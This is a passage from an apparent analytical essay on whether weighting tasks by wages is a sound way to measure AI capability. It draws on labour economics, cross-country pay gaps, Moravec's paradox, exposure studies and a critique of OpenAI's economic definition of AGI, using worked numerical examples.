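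Licensing therefore gives each worker more weight but the occupation less, because a worker's total pay rises by about 18% (1.15 × 1.03) while the occupation's wage bill falls by about 16% (1.15 × 1.03 × 0.71 = 0.84).

Some of the extra pay may reflect better work. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers' greater willingness to pay offsets 80% of the rise in prices, so a licensed dental assistant may not be doing quite the same work as an unlicensed one. Their main results cover only occupations that some states license and others don't, so they provide little evidence about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence everywhere.

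Unions change the relative pay of occupations. In *Occupational Skill Premia around the World*, Kunst, Freeman and Oostendorp (2020) used wages in 162 occupations from 1953 to 2008 to test how pay within each occupation and country changed with the share of workers in unions, after allowing for education, trade and GDP per worker. Higher union membership raised pay more in less skilled occupations than in highly skilled ones. When membership falls, wage weights therefore shift towards skilled occupations even if nobody's tasks change. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of union and non-union workers in the same job, because the researchers had membership figures only for whole countries, and other things may have changed at the same time.

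Pay can also fall below what work adds to output when an employer has few rivals for workers, a situation economists call *monopsony*. Suppose the only hospital in a town employs ten nurses at $40 an hour and would have to offer $42 to attract an eleventh. If all nurses must get the same pay, the eleventh costs $42 plus a $2 raise for each of the other ten, or $62 an hour. If she would add only $60 an hour, the hospital will stop at ten nurses and keep paying them $40. Weighting work by wages then gives nursing only two-thirds of the weight that its marginal product of $60 would justify.

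A minimum wage of $42 would improve the weights in this case. The hospital would have to pay the first ten nurses $42 anyway, so hiring an eleventh would add only $42 to its wage bill and be worthwhile. In a competitive market, by contrast, employers cut jobs until the last worker adds at least the minimum. Pay still equals marginal product, but each remaining worker's weight rises even though the work is the same.

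Visa rules can also weaken workers' bargaining power by making it harder to change employers. The H-1B visa lets American firms hire skilled foreigners for six years. Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, estimates that these workers earn 16% less than comparable natives. Other economists dispute the finding, and the gap may also reflect differences between workers that the data don't record.

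A government may set public-sector pay by a published scale. A physics teacher and a history teacher with the same experience earn the same, even if schools have dozens of applicants for the history job and none for the physics one. State schools don't sell their lessons, so there is no market price to compare with the teachers' pay. If the government raises the whole scale by 5%, teaching's weight rises by almost 5%, even if the lessons stay the same.

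Pay may also fall when women enter an occupation. If a million people keep doing the same work but their average pay falls from $60,000 to $54,000, the occupation loses about a tenth of its wage weight. Researchers disagree about the cause. Employers may value work less once women do it, in which case wage weights include that prejudice. But women may also move into occupations that men are leaving because pay is already falling, and new entrants usually have less experience, which can lower average pay. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by tracking occupations for decades to see whether the share of women or the pay changes first.

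### Big Macs per hour

Pay for the same work differs much more between countries. Ashenfelter (2012), in *Comparing Real Wage Rates*, collected the wages of McDonald's crew members in more than 60 countries. The company's 600-page manual standardises the work, with timetables and photographs for preparing the food, so workers use nearly the same skills and equipment everywhere. The figures below are for 2007, in US dollars at market exchange rates.

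| Place | Hourly pay | Price of a Big Mac | Big Macs per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $9.44 | $4.23 | 2.23 |
| Japan | $7.37 | $2.39 | 3.09 |
| United States | $7.33 | $3.04 | 2.41 |
| Russia | $2.34 | $1.96 | 1.19 |
| China | $0.81 | $1.42 | 0.57 |
| India | $0.46 | $1.29 | 0.35 |

An American crew member earned 16 times as much as an Indian one in dollars, and about seven times as much when measured by how many Big Macs the wages could buy. Ashenfelter attributes these gaps almost entirely to differences in the productivity of whole economies rather than in the workers' skills.

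The economists Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson explained in 1964 how productivity in one industry can raise pay in another. Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour in a rich country and one in a poor country. Both countries export shirts at a world price of $2. If we ignore the cost of cloth and machines, factory pay is $20 an hour in the rich country and $2 in the poor one.

Barbers in both countries give two haircuts an hour. Factory workers in the rich country are better at making shirts and earn more for it, so a barbershop there has to pay about $20 an hour to keep its barbers from leaving for the factory. A haircut costs about $10 in the rich country and $1 in the poor one, and the rich country's barbers earn ten times as much for the same work.

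Ashenfelter expresses the price of a product that uses both local labour and traded goods as:

price = w^a × p^(1−a)

Here w is the local wage, p is the price of traded goods, assumed to be the same everywhere, and a is the share of the product's cost that goes to local labour. For the haircut a is 1, and for a Big Mac Ashenfelter's estimate implies about 0.4. If wages are 16 times as high, the formula makes the burger about 3.0 times as expensive (16^0.4), so an hour's pay buys 5.3 times as many. The actual ratios between the United States and India were 2.4 and 6.9, reasonably close for such a simple model.

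The barber example is consistent with the premise that pay equals what work adds to output. Customers in the rich country pay $20 for an hour's haircuts, and the barber earns $20. But an equally skilled barber adds ten times as much to output in the rich country as in the other, so output is not a reliable measure of skill.

High minimum wages are harder to reconcile with the premise. Ashenfelter found that in countries with them, McDonald's pay was unusually high compared with output per hour across the economy. Danish crew members earned 2.57 times as much as American ones, or nearly $19 an hour. Denmark's wage floors come from union agreements rather than a national law. This is a correlation across countries, so it can't separate the effect of a wage floor from Denmark's other differences.

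### Moving the worker

Even with the same manual, workers in different countries may differ in ways that affect their pay. In *The Place Premium*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2008) tried to compare equally productive workers. Using data on more than two million people in 43 countries, they matched immigrants in the United States with workers in their home countries by education, country of schooling, experience, sex and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Emigrants may be more ambitious or able than people who stay, so the researchers used five further methods to correct for differences they couldn't observe.

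After these corrections, a worker from Bolivia, the median country, would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States as at home. The ratio was about 3.5 for Filipinos and 8.4 for Nigerians. In a later version, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2019) estimated that barriers to migration cost each low-skilled man more than $13,700 a year on average.

An Indian software company provided a better test. Random processing of US visas determined which of its programmers moved abroad and which stayed, so the two groups should have been equally able on average. They worked in the same teams with the same technology. *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps* (Clemens, 2010) found that working outside India raised the same programmer's pay sixfold. A later analysis, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens, 2013), found that the combined differences in skill, technology and how easily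 the product can be traded explain much less than half of the gap.

This result could mean that programmers add more to output when they work in America, perhaps because they are closer to customers. It could also mean that the company pays what it needs to pay in each place, whatever the work adds. Only the second interpretation contradicts the premise. Clemens favours the first and estimates that, in this industry, location accounts for about three-quarters of the productivity gap between workers in India and those in the richest countries, but that estimate depends on assumptions about competition.

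Fully remote work makes the first interpretation less convincing. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) studied a large job platform where freelancers around the world compete for the same jobs. On average, Indian workers charged about a third as much as American workers. The worker's country explained 31% of the variation in wages even after the researchers allowed for experience, test scores, client ratings and occupation, while the employer's country explained only 0.04%.

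When a country's currency lost 10% against the dollar, its freelancers' dollar wages fell by about 2%. The depreciation didn't change their skills, but it lowered the dollar value of the local jobs they could take instead. Brinatti and colleagues conclude that local labour markets partly determine remote pay. Unmeasured differences in skill may still explain some of the gap between countries.

Differences in pay between countries affect scores based on freelance prices, such as dollars earned on the Remote Labor Index. A project that cost $200 from an Indian freelancer might have cost $600 from an American one. The same brief and finished work would then count three times as much towards the score.

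Large companies sometimes base pay abroad on pay at home. Hjort, Li and Sarsons (2025) studied the foreign offices of 1,200 multinationals. When a minimum wage or a change in exchange rates raised pay at headquarters, people in the same position abroad also received part of the increase. The researchers attribute this to company-wide rules for setting pay rather than changes in technology or employment. This is fairly direct evidence against the premise, since a law in one country can raise pay in another without changing what the work adds there.

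### Why a sixteenfold gap may not matter

A pay gap between countries affects the weights within each country only if the gap is larger for some occupations than for others. If everyone in a country earned 16 times as much, each occupation's wage bill and the national total would both be 16 times as large, so the weights would stay the same. In the Balassa–Samuelson example, barbers and factory workers both earn ten times as much in the rich country, so if the two countries had the same number of each, an AI system would get the same wage-weighted score in either.

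Weights change when the pay ratio between occupations changes, even if their order stays the same. If a lawyer earns four times as much as a clerk in one country and eight times as much in another, lawyers are paid more than clerks in both, but each lawyer's weight relative to a clerk's is twice as large in the second country.

Freeman and Oostendorp (2000), in *Wages Around the World*, turned an International Labour Organization survey into comparable pay figures for 161 occupations in more than 150 countries. They found that the gap between skilled and unskilled pay is generally larger in poorer countries, and that national income and wage-setting institutions, including unions, were the main influences on relative pay.

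*The Missing Middle Managers*, by Hjort, Malmberg and Schoellman, gives more detailed evidence from a consulting firm's records of over 300,000 workers in 146 countries. The firm used the same job titles everywhere. Where GDP per worker was 1% higher, cleaners, guards and drivers earned 0.33% more on average, clerical workers 0.26% more, professionals such as accountants 0.21% more and top managers only 0.16% more. In the poorest tenth of countries, top managers earned about 12 times as much as cleaners, guards and drivers.

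Those figures probably overstate the effect for whole economies, because the records come from large modern firms, mostly multinationals. In the poorest countries, these firms pay their managers and professionals as much as the top few per cent of those groups earn in national surveys. Hjort and colleagues note that the extra pay for education is fairly similar in rich and poor countries.

### One AI system in three countries

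A hypothetical AI system can do 10% of cleaners' work, 90% of secretaries' work, 80% of accountants' work and 40% of senior managers' work in each of three invented countries. GDP per worker in the middle-income country is a tenth of the rich country's, and in the poor country it is a fiftieth of the rich country's. For each country, the table shows how many of every 100 workers are in each occupation and their annual pay.

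| Occupation | AI can do | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 10% | 40 at $35,000 | 65 at $16,400 | 90 at $9,600 |
| Secretaries | 90% | 20 at $45,000 | 15 at $24,700 | 5 at $16,300 |
| Accountants | 80% | 30 at $80,000 | 15 at $49,300 | 4 at $35,200 |
| Senior managers | 40% | 10 at $180,000 | 5 at $124,500 | 1 at $96,300 |

The employment figures and the rich country's pay are made up. Pay in the other two countries follows the pattern in the consulting firm's records. For example, cleaners in the poor country earn $35,000 / 50^0.33, or about $9,600. Cleaners therefore earn 3.6 times as much in the rich country as in the poor one, and managers only 1.9 times as much.

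| Weights | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pay and local employment | 55% | 46% | 26% |
| Local pay, rich country's employment | 55% | 57% | 57% |
| Local employment only | 50% | 34% | 17% |

When work is weighted by wages, the system can do most of the work in the rich country but not in the other two. Differences in pay explain very little of this. If the poor country had the same mix of jobs as the rich one, its pay ratios would change the score only from 55% to 57%. The poor country's actual score is much lower because 90 of its 100 workers are cleaners.

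Relative pay has little effect on the score here, partly because the higher weight for accountants raises it while the higher weight for managers lowers it. The system is good at accounting but weak at management. If it could do 90% of managers' work, switching to the poor country's pay while keeping the rich country's employment would raise its score from 69% to 75%.

### Averages, local prices and hours

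Averaging over several countries can reduce the influence of a single country's institutions, but it requires another decision about how to weight the countries. The simple average of the three wage-weighted scores is 42%. If each country has the same number of workers and we add their pay together in dollars, the combined score is 49%, because the rich country has 62% of the total pay.

Averaging works well for random differences. If one country has a licensing rule that raises dentists' pay and another has a pay scale that lowers it, the two effects may roughly cancel out. Averaging also helps with poor data. In the database that Kunst and colleagues used, the average country reported wages for only 22 years and 78 occupations, so the data must be quite noisy.

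Averaging pay across countries doesn't remove differences that many countries share. Kunst and colleagues found that the spread of pay between occupations narrowed in 76 of 91 countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, then widened in 68 of them by the 2000s. An average over all 91 would still have shown this narrowing and widening. More education had increased the supply of skilled workers, which lowered their relative pay. Weaker unions and growing trade later helped raise it. The ranking of occupations by pay changed much less.

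Such variation in pay is a bias if the score is meant to measure capability, which shouldn't give accounting more weight than cleaning because a country has few graduates or weak unions. But if the score is meant to measure what employers in that country spend, the variation is part of what it measures.

Another option is to convert pay using *purchasing power parity*, which makes living standards comparable by adjusting for the fact that a dollar buys more in some countries than in others. The conversion multiplies everyone's pay in a country by the same number, so it can affect the score only when countries are combined. Hjort and colleagues report that it raises average pay in their data for the poorest countries from $18,400 to $51,900, a factor of 2.8. Multiplying pay by 2.8 in the poor country and by an assumed 2 in the middle-income one would lower the combined score from 49% to 46%.

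Purchasing power is also an odd basis for measuring output. Ashenfelter links pay at market exchange rates to productivity, and pay adjusted for local prices to workers' welfare. Pay for the same work still differs after this adjustment. The American crew member could buy about seven times as many Big Macs as the Indian one.

Weighting by hours worked ignores pay. An hour of nursing counts the same whether the town has one hospital or ten, and pay scales and prejudice against women's work have no direct effect. But an hour of cleaning also counts as much as an hour of surgery, which seems a poor measure of economic value. Differences between countries also remain. If everyone in the example works the same hours, the scores range from 17% to 50%, slightly wider than with wage weights.

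Institutions also affect how many hours people work. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates imply that licensing reduces total hours in an occupation by about 27% (1.03 × 0.71 = 0.73) and its wage bill by 16%. Weighting by total hours instead of the wage bill therefore makes the effect of licensing on the occupation larger.

A developer could instead report the range of scores across countries, which is 26% to 55% for the example system. The range doesn't correct any country's weights, but it shows whether the choice between them matters. A system that scored above 50% in every country would do most of the paid work whichever country's weights were used. For the example system, an accurate claim would have to name a country, such as "most paid work in the rich country". OpenAI's charter doesn't name a country, and GDPval uses American occupations and wages.

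## Moravec's paradox and the pay of hard tasks

Even if wages exactly matched what each person's work adds to output, they would measure a machine's capability only if work that takes skill for people were also hard for machines. Robotics researchers doubted this decades ago. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Computer scientists call this Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the popular version, which is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa.

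### Why chess is easier than moving the pieces

By 1965, computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good draughts. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their machines. Moravec (1991) recalls the result as a shock in *The Universal Robot*. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, a desk-sized computer could play grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, while a robot that found and moved ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

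Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't especially good at it. Picking up a cup seems easier to us than playing chess because we are much better at it.

Moravec also tried to measure the difference. Extrapolating from the nerve circuits of the retina, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations a second, about as many as 10,000 of the best supercomputers of the time could do. He estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Its advantage over people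 therefore varied by a factor of a trillion between tasks. The exact figure is unreliable because it is based on one small part of the nervous system, but even a much smaller gap would make human effort a bad measure of how hard a task is for a machine.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Moravec's account explains why people underestimate how hard seeing is. The economist David Autor was more interested in why programmers couldn't copy the skill. Before machine learning, a programmer had to understand every step of a task and write it down. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) borrowed the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that people know more than they can tell. A cook breaks an egg on the edge of a bowl, and a birdwatcher names a species from a glimpse, but neither could write out the rules they follow.

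Autor prefers Polanyi's observation to Moravec's because it also explains why arithmetic and logic were easy to program. People invented those methods as explicit rules that were already written down. Polanyi's observation applies to more than physical skills. Autor's examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly include writing a persuasive paragraph and coming up with a hypothesis.

He and two colleagues had earlier divided work into three kinds of tasks. *Routine* tasks follow rules that a programmer can write out in full, as in much bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production. *Abstract* tasks, such as those of managers and professionals, require problem-solving, intuition and persuasion. *Manual* tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and caring for people at home, require adapting physically, recognizing sights and speech, and interacting with people.

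The computers of that period were suited to routine work, which was mostly in the middle of the pay scale, so they did badly at both ends. Middle-skill occupations fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while the shares of high-paid and low-paid work grew. Autor warns that trade, weaker unions and other changes also contributed, so the fall doesn't reflect only what computers could do. But the pattern doesn't fit the idea that work gets steadily harder or easier for machines as pay rises.

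### Scarce in machines, plentiful in people

Managers and cleaners both did work that computers couldn't do, yet managers earned far more. Autor attributes the gap to the supply of workers. Most manual jobs need little formal training, so when their pay goes up, people from other jobs soon apply. In May 2025, American hotel and household cleaners earned an average of $17.83 an hour and cashiers $15.95, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many cashiers could apply the next day if hotels offered cleaners $20, but if hospitals raised surgeons' pay, the extra surgeons would need years of training first.

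Competition from other workers can limit how much a worker gains from having a skill that machines lack. Between 2000 and 2007, employment grew faster in low-paid manual jobs than in any other group, but pay in those jobs generally fell. Autor's "strong hunch" is that people who could no longer find routine work competed for manual jobs instead, which increased the supply of workers even though the jobs were still as hard to automate.

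Moravec thought people failed to appreciate perception because every human being, and most animals, can do it. When almost everyone has a skill, employers can also hire people to use it cheaply. A home care aide has to cross a cluttered bedroom, lift a frightened patient without hurting them and judge from the patient's face whether to stop. A machine that did all this reliably would be a remarkable feat of engineering, but aides earn about half the national average.

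### Which tasks get the weight

The table shows how this affects wage weights. The employment and pay figures are Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for May 2025, and the last column is each occupation's share of the national wage bill.

| Occupation | Mainly physical? | Workers | Average pay | Wage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | No | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | 2.3% |
| Medical transcriptionists | No | 41,550 | $41,710 | 0.02% |
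| Dental hygienists | Yes | 222,740 | $98,990 | 0.2% |
| Home health and personal care aides | Yes | 4,305,810 | $36,120 | 1.4% |
| Janitors and cleaners | Yes | 2,209,760 | $38,760 | 0.8% |
| Restaurant cooks | Yes | 1,409,890 | $38,730 | 0.5% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Yes | 860,670 | $37,080 | 0.3% |

A system that outperformed software developers would gain 2.3 points out of 100 in a wage-weighted score for the whole economy. A robot that outperformed maids and housekeeping cleaners would gain only 0.3 points, although it would have to work in thousands of differently arranged rooms. If it also outperformed janitors, restaurant cooks and care aides, it would gain 3.0 points in total. Those four occupations employ more than five times as many people as software development, but their total pay is only about 1.3 times as large.

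Progress has been much faster in software. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours. Developers also have to find out what their clients want, so this doesn't mean that models can do the whole job. Still, weighting tasks by wages gives a lot of credit for a kind of work where machines are advancing quickly, and very little for housework.

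Other occupations don't fit this pattern. Speech recognition can largely do the work of medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into written reports and earn well below the national average. Lift installers and repairers earn $109,820 a year for physical work in cramped shafts that differ from one old building to the next. Dental hygienists also earn far more than average for delicate work with their hands. Among these occupations, the better-paid work is probably harder for machines, as it must be if wages are to be a good way to weight tasks.

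### What exposure studies find

Examples can support almost any pattern, so it's better to look at every occupation. *Exposure studies* do this by rating how much of each occupation's work an AI system could do or speed up. An influential early one was *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. Higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. But this was a forecast of what models might do, and halving the time a worker spends on a task is much less than doing the task without the worker.

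In 2026, Gan applied a stricter test, using a language model to rate whether a leading model with ordinary tools could do each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks to a professional standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.49 for the 400 white-collar occupations and 0.36 for all 798 occupations, which implies an average of about 0.23 for the other 398. White-collar work generally pays more, so the broad pattern of the earlier study seems to hold.

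Gan's results also suggest that the old rule about routine work no longer holds. Among white-collar occupations, the capability score had almost no correlation with how routine the work was (−0.07). Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for a persuasive paragraph. This makes Polanyi's paradox less of an obstacle for text, where people have left millions of examples, than for physical skills such as gripping an egg, where far fewer recordings show how much force to use.

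The link between pay and exposure to AI may have more to do with whether a job is done on a computer than with how hard it is. Gan cites a finding by Lambert and Schindler (2026) that an occupation's exposure is highly correlated with how easily people can do the work from home. Jobs that people can do from home also pay more on average. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it will score well on office work whether the thinking is hard or easy. A fairer test of whether pay tracks difficulty would compare occupations within office work, or within physical work.

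The scores are also judgements about tasks rather than results from doing them. Gan compared his scores with a measure of how much people in each occupation use AI. The correlation was 0.60 across all the occupations he could match and 0.48 among white-collar ones, so the scores account for about 36% and 23% of the variation in use. Employers may have good reasons not to use a capable system, but the unexplained variation is large enough that many of the scores could also be wrong.

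### Longer tasks

A task's price is its hourly pay multiplied by the hours it takes, so a test that weights tasks by price gives more weight to longer ones at the same hourly pay. If long tasks are harder for machines, prices partly reflect that difficulty even when hourly wages don't.

The two large tests of paid work disagree about whether models do worse on longer tasks. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The Center for AI Safety therefore declined to use *time-horizon analysis*, which summarises a model by the length, in human working time, of the tasks it can reliably complete.

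Both results can be right, because task length has a different effect within one kind of work than across many kinds. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Longer tasks should therefore be harder than similar shorter ones. The Center for AI Safety accepts that this holds within fields such as coding.

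How hard a task is for an AI system can depend more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Current models struggle to transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they quickly finish digital art that takes a person hours. In the invented results below, an AI system does worse on longer projects within both kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Short projects passed | Long projects passed |
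|---|---|---|
| Digital art | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Music transcription | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| **Both** | **10 of 100 (10%)** | **13 of 100 (13%)** |

The overall pass rate still rises with length, because most of the long projects are digital art and most of the short ones are transcription. A similar mix of projects could explain the flat line on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects are more varied than GDPval's mostly document-based tasks.

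The index also has too few successes to rule out a moderate decline. Claude Fable 5 passed 38 of the index's 240 projects. If we split the projects by length into four groups of 60, a pass rate of about 16% in each group would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Several models show the same pattern, but they all attempted the same projects, so their results aren't independent evidence. Task length may not explain GDPval's decline, because its long tasks may come from occupations that are harder for models anyway.

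The mixed result means that a definition based on paid work can't rely on a task's price to measure its difficulty, even when the hours are accurate. A tester could use human time to compare two spreadsheets of different sizes, but not to compare a spreadsheet with a piece of music.

### The missing quadrants

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the essay AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results, but the sample is difficult to choose.

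Narayanan thinks AI researchers select which tasks to discuss without noticing. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, because programmers routinely solve thousands of these. They also pay little attention to tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, because there is so little progress to report. They concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ. Football interests them because people show it can be done, and web search because it makes people more productive.

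Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard for people and machines. Half of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, and so are half of the tasks that are easy for people, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. But if researchers discuss only the 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task they discuss that is hard for people is easy for machines. Moravec's paradox then looks like a general law only because of which tasks they chose.

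The objection is good, but it doesn't show that the full set of tasks has no pattern. Nobody can count all conceivable tasks, and the result would depend on how finely we divided them. A definition based on paid work at least avoids this problem, because it requires sampling only the tasks that employers and customers pay for. Few people earn a living by playing noughts and crosses or reading undeciphered scripts, so the two groups that Narayanan says researchers ignore are probably smaller among paid tasks. To test whether tasks that are harder for machines pay more, a researcher could sample tasks from every occupation, in proportion to its total pay, and see which ones machines can do. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't settle the question because they leave out physical work, where Moravec would expect machines to do worst.

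Even a fair test would need repeating. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. This came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, and from fast graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas existed before Moravec published his book. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the fads of the previous decade that had worked in simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. But he had also argued, correctly, that machines needed far more computing power.

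Narayanan suggests that feedback may be what limits machine reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and immediately register who won each, but there is no equally quick and accurate way to tell which of a program's millions of legal arguments are good. If he is right, law is much harder than chess for machines, although both demand a lot of reasoning from people. A lawyer's wage doesn't reflect this difference, since clients pay the same whether or not a computer could check the argument.

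Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the more cautious and defensible claim that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but took until the 2010s to match people at marking out each cat in a photograph. A weak correlation is consistent with lift repair being hard for both people and machines, as well as with chess being harder for people and housework being harder for machines.

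### Homes, warehouses and roads

Moravec expected mass-produced, general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. They would start in factories and eventually become cheap enough for some households, where they might clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He thought that by the 2020s robots would rehearse a job in simulation before doing it. When Narayanan wrote his essay in early 2026, people were still wondering about robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers at home.

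Warehouses are easier for robots because they have flat floors and standard shelves. Many large ones already use mobile robots to carry goods, but people still do much of the handling. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*, the ten largest American occupations included stockers and order fillers, who earned an average of $39,540, and labourers who move freight by hand, who earned an average of $42,260. Those figures include many people who work outside warehouses. They also reflect cost as well as what robots can do, since an employer may keep a worker because a capable robot would be more expensive.

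Machines have made much more progress at driving. Polanyi used it as one of his examples, writing that studying the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Driverless cars and trucks are now in use, and Narayanan describes the cars as already much safer than human drivers. Driving relies on perception and quick reactions, and most adults can do it, so Moravec's paradox suggests it should be very hard to automate. Automating it did take a long time, but machines could drive before they could reliably tidy a bedroom.

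Narayanan warns against assuming that robotics will stay difficult. Researchers who were confident in 2010 about the limits of computer vision would soon have been wrong, and a similar breakthrough in handling objects could come just as suddenly. A robot that learned to clean hotel rooms would barely raise a wage-weighted score, but the same advance might soon spread to kitchens, hospitals and building sites.

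### A poor guide in either direction

Pay can also influence what machines learn to do, because companies have more reason to automate expensive work. A system that did half the work of American software developers would replace labour worth about $125 billion a year, while a robot that did half the work of maids and housekeeping cleaners would replace about $16 billion. The gap in progress between the two kinds of work may reflect how much money and effort companies have put into each, as well as how hard they are. An exposure study can't separate these explanations, because it rates what machines can do, not how much anyone spent on teaching them.

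The evidence doesn't support treating well-paid work as either harder or easier for machines. Earlier computers mostly took over work in the middle of the pay scale, whereas language models do better at office work than kitchen work, and well-paid manual trades remain difficult to automate. Weighting each worker by one divided by their pay, instead of by their pay, would therefore be no improvement. A medical transcriptionist would then count 2.6 times as much as a lift repairer, although speech recognition can do much of the transcriptionist's work and robots can do very little lift repair.

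## When automation changes what work is worth

Wage weights describe what employers pay at a particular time. A machine that does a job well and cheaply changes what employers pay for that job, and so changes its weight. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, thinks this undermines OpenAI's definition. If a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, he argues, that work "will simply cease to be so economically valuable", and people will mostly move to other valuable work. People a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined a financial controller or a rheumatologist. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than people at the work they invented in response to it. The definition would therefore become harder to meet whenever a machine came close to meeting it.

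This objection works only if "valuable" means "highly priced". Bread feeds people as well as it did when most of them grew wheat, but it takes far fewer hours of labour to make. A definition based on the full benefit of work to buyers would avoid the objection, but that benefit is much harder to measure than prices.

### Did farm machinery ever pass?

Togelius's main example is farming, which has a long statistical record. In *Agriculture*, Olmstead gives the share of American workers on farms and the labour needed to grow an acre of wheat.

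| Year | Share of workforce in farming | Hours per acre of wheat | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 72% | 50–60 | Walking plough, sickle and flail |
| 1890 | 43% | 8–10 | Horse-drawn seeder, binder and thresher |
| 1930 | 22% | 3–4 | Tractor and combine harvester |

Between 1820 and 1890, better equipment cut the labour needed for an acre of wheat by about 84%. Farming employed 72% of workers in 1820, so if all farm work had changed as much, machines and horses would have replaced about 60% of that year's labour (84% of 72%), which counts as "most". But by 1890 farming employed only 43% of workers, so even a machine that did every farm job perfectly would not have done "most" work, measured by share of workers that year.

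If each kind of work is weighted by its share at the time, farm machines could have met the definition only while farming was more than half of all work. In 1850 its share was 64%, so machines would have had to do at least 78% of farm work. They did far less, since farmers were still planting maize by hand. The joke that OpenAI's charter would once have described the combustion engine also fails for the United States, because farming was no longer more than half of all work by 1892, when the first successful petrol tractor was built there.

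The machines were less capable than the wheat example suggests. Inventors didn't patent a successful cotton picker until 1928, and nearly all of this equipment needed a driver. The figures also count workers rather than pay, but wages would be a poor measure of the work done in 1820 because enslaved people did much of the farming unpaid.

In England and Wales, most men had left farming before such machines existed. The share of men working in agriculture fell from 78% in 1381 to 64% in 1601 and 47% in 1701 (Shaw-Taylor, 2024, *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*). *When did Britain industrialise?* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2012) connects the growth of other work from the early seventeenth century to rising output per farm worker. So people do move to other work when one kind needs fewer of them, as Togelius expects, but machines aren't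 the only reason it needs fewer.

Farm machinery therefore met the definition only under the old weights. A language model, by contrast, would fail under the weights of 1820, even if it did every desk job in America that year. Togelius points out that a language model taken back to the distant past would be of little use, because it couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat.

### Three sets of weights

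"Most economically valuable work" could refer to the work of a fixed past year (base-year weights), the work of the year the system is tested (current weights), or the work that remains valuable once the economy has adjusted to the system (adjusted weights). An invented economy shows how much these can differ.

At the start, 100 people each earn $100 a day. Sixty do task A and 40 do task B, so A has 60% of the wage bill. An AI system then learns to do A better than people, for a twentieth of the price. Customers buy three times as much A, or 180 days' worth at $5 each, for $900. Nobody can retrain for B quickly, and pay for B rises by half to $150 a day, or $6,000 for all 40 workers. A's share of spending is now $900 / $6,900, or about 13%.

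Some years later, 40 of the people who used to do A have retrained for B. The other 20 do a new task, C. Pay is back to $100 a day, and customers buy five times as much A as they did at the start.

| Task | Before AI | Soon after | After the economy adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (done by AI) | $6,000 (60%) | $900 (13%) | $1,500 (13%) |
| B | $4,000 (40%) | $6,000 (87%) | $8,000 (70%) |
| C | – | – | $2,000 (17%) |
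| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$6,900** | **$11,500** |

The system always does only A. It scores 60% with the old weights, which is a pass, and 13% with either set of new weights, which is a fail. If it is judged by current weights, it passes on the day of its release, when those are still the old weights, and fails later without getting any worse.

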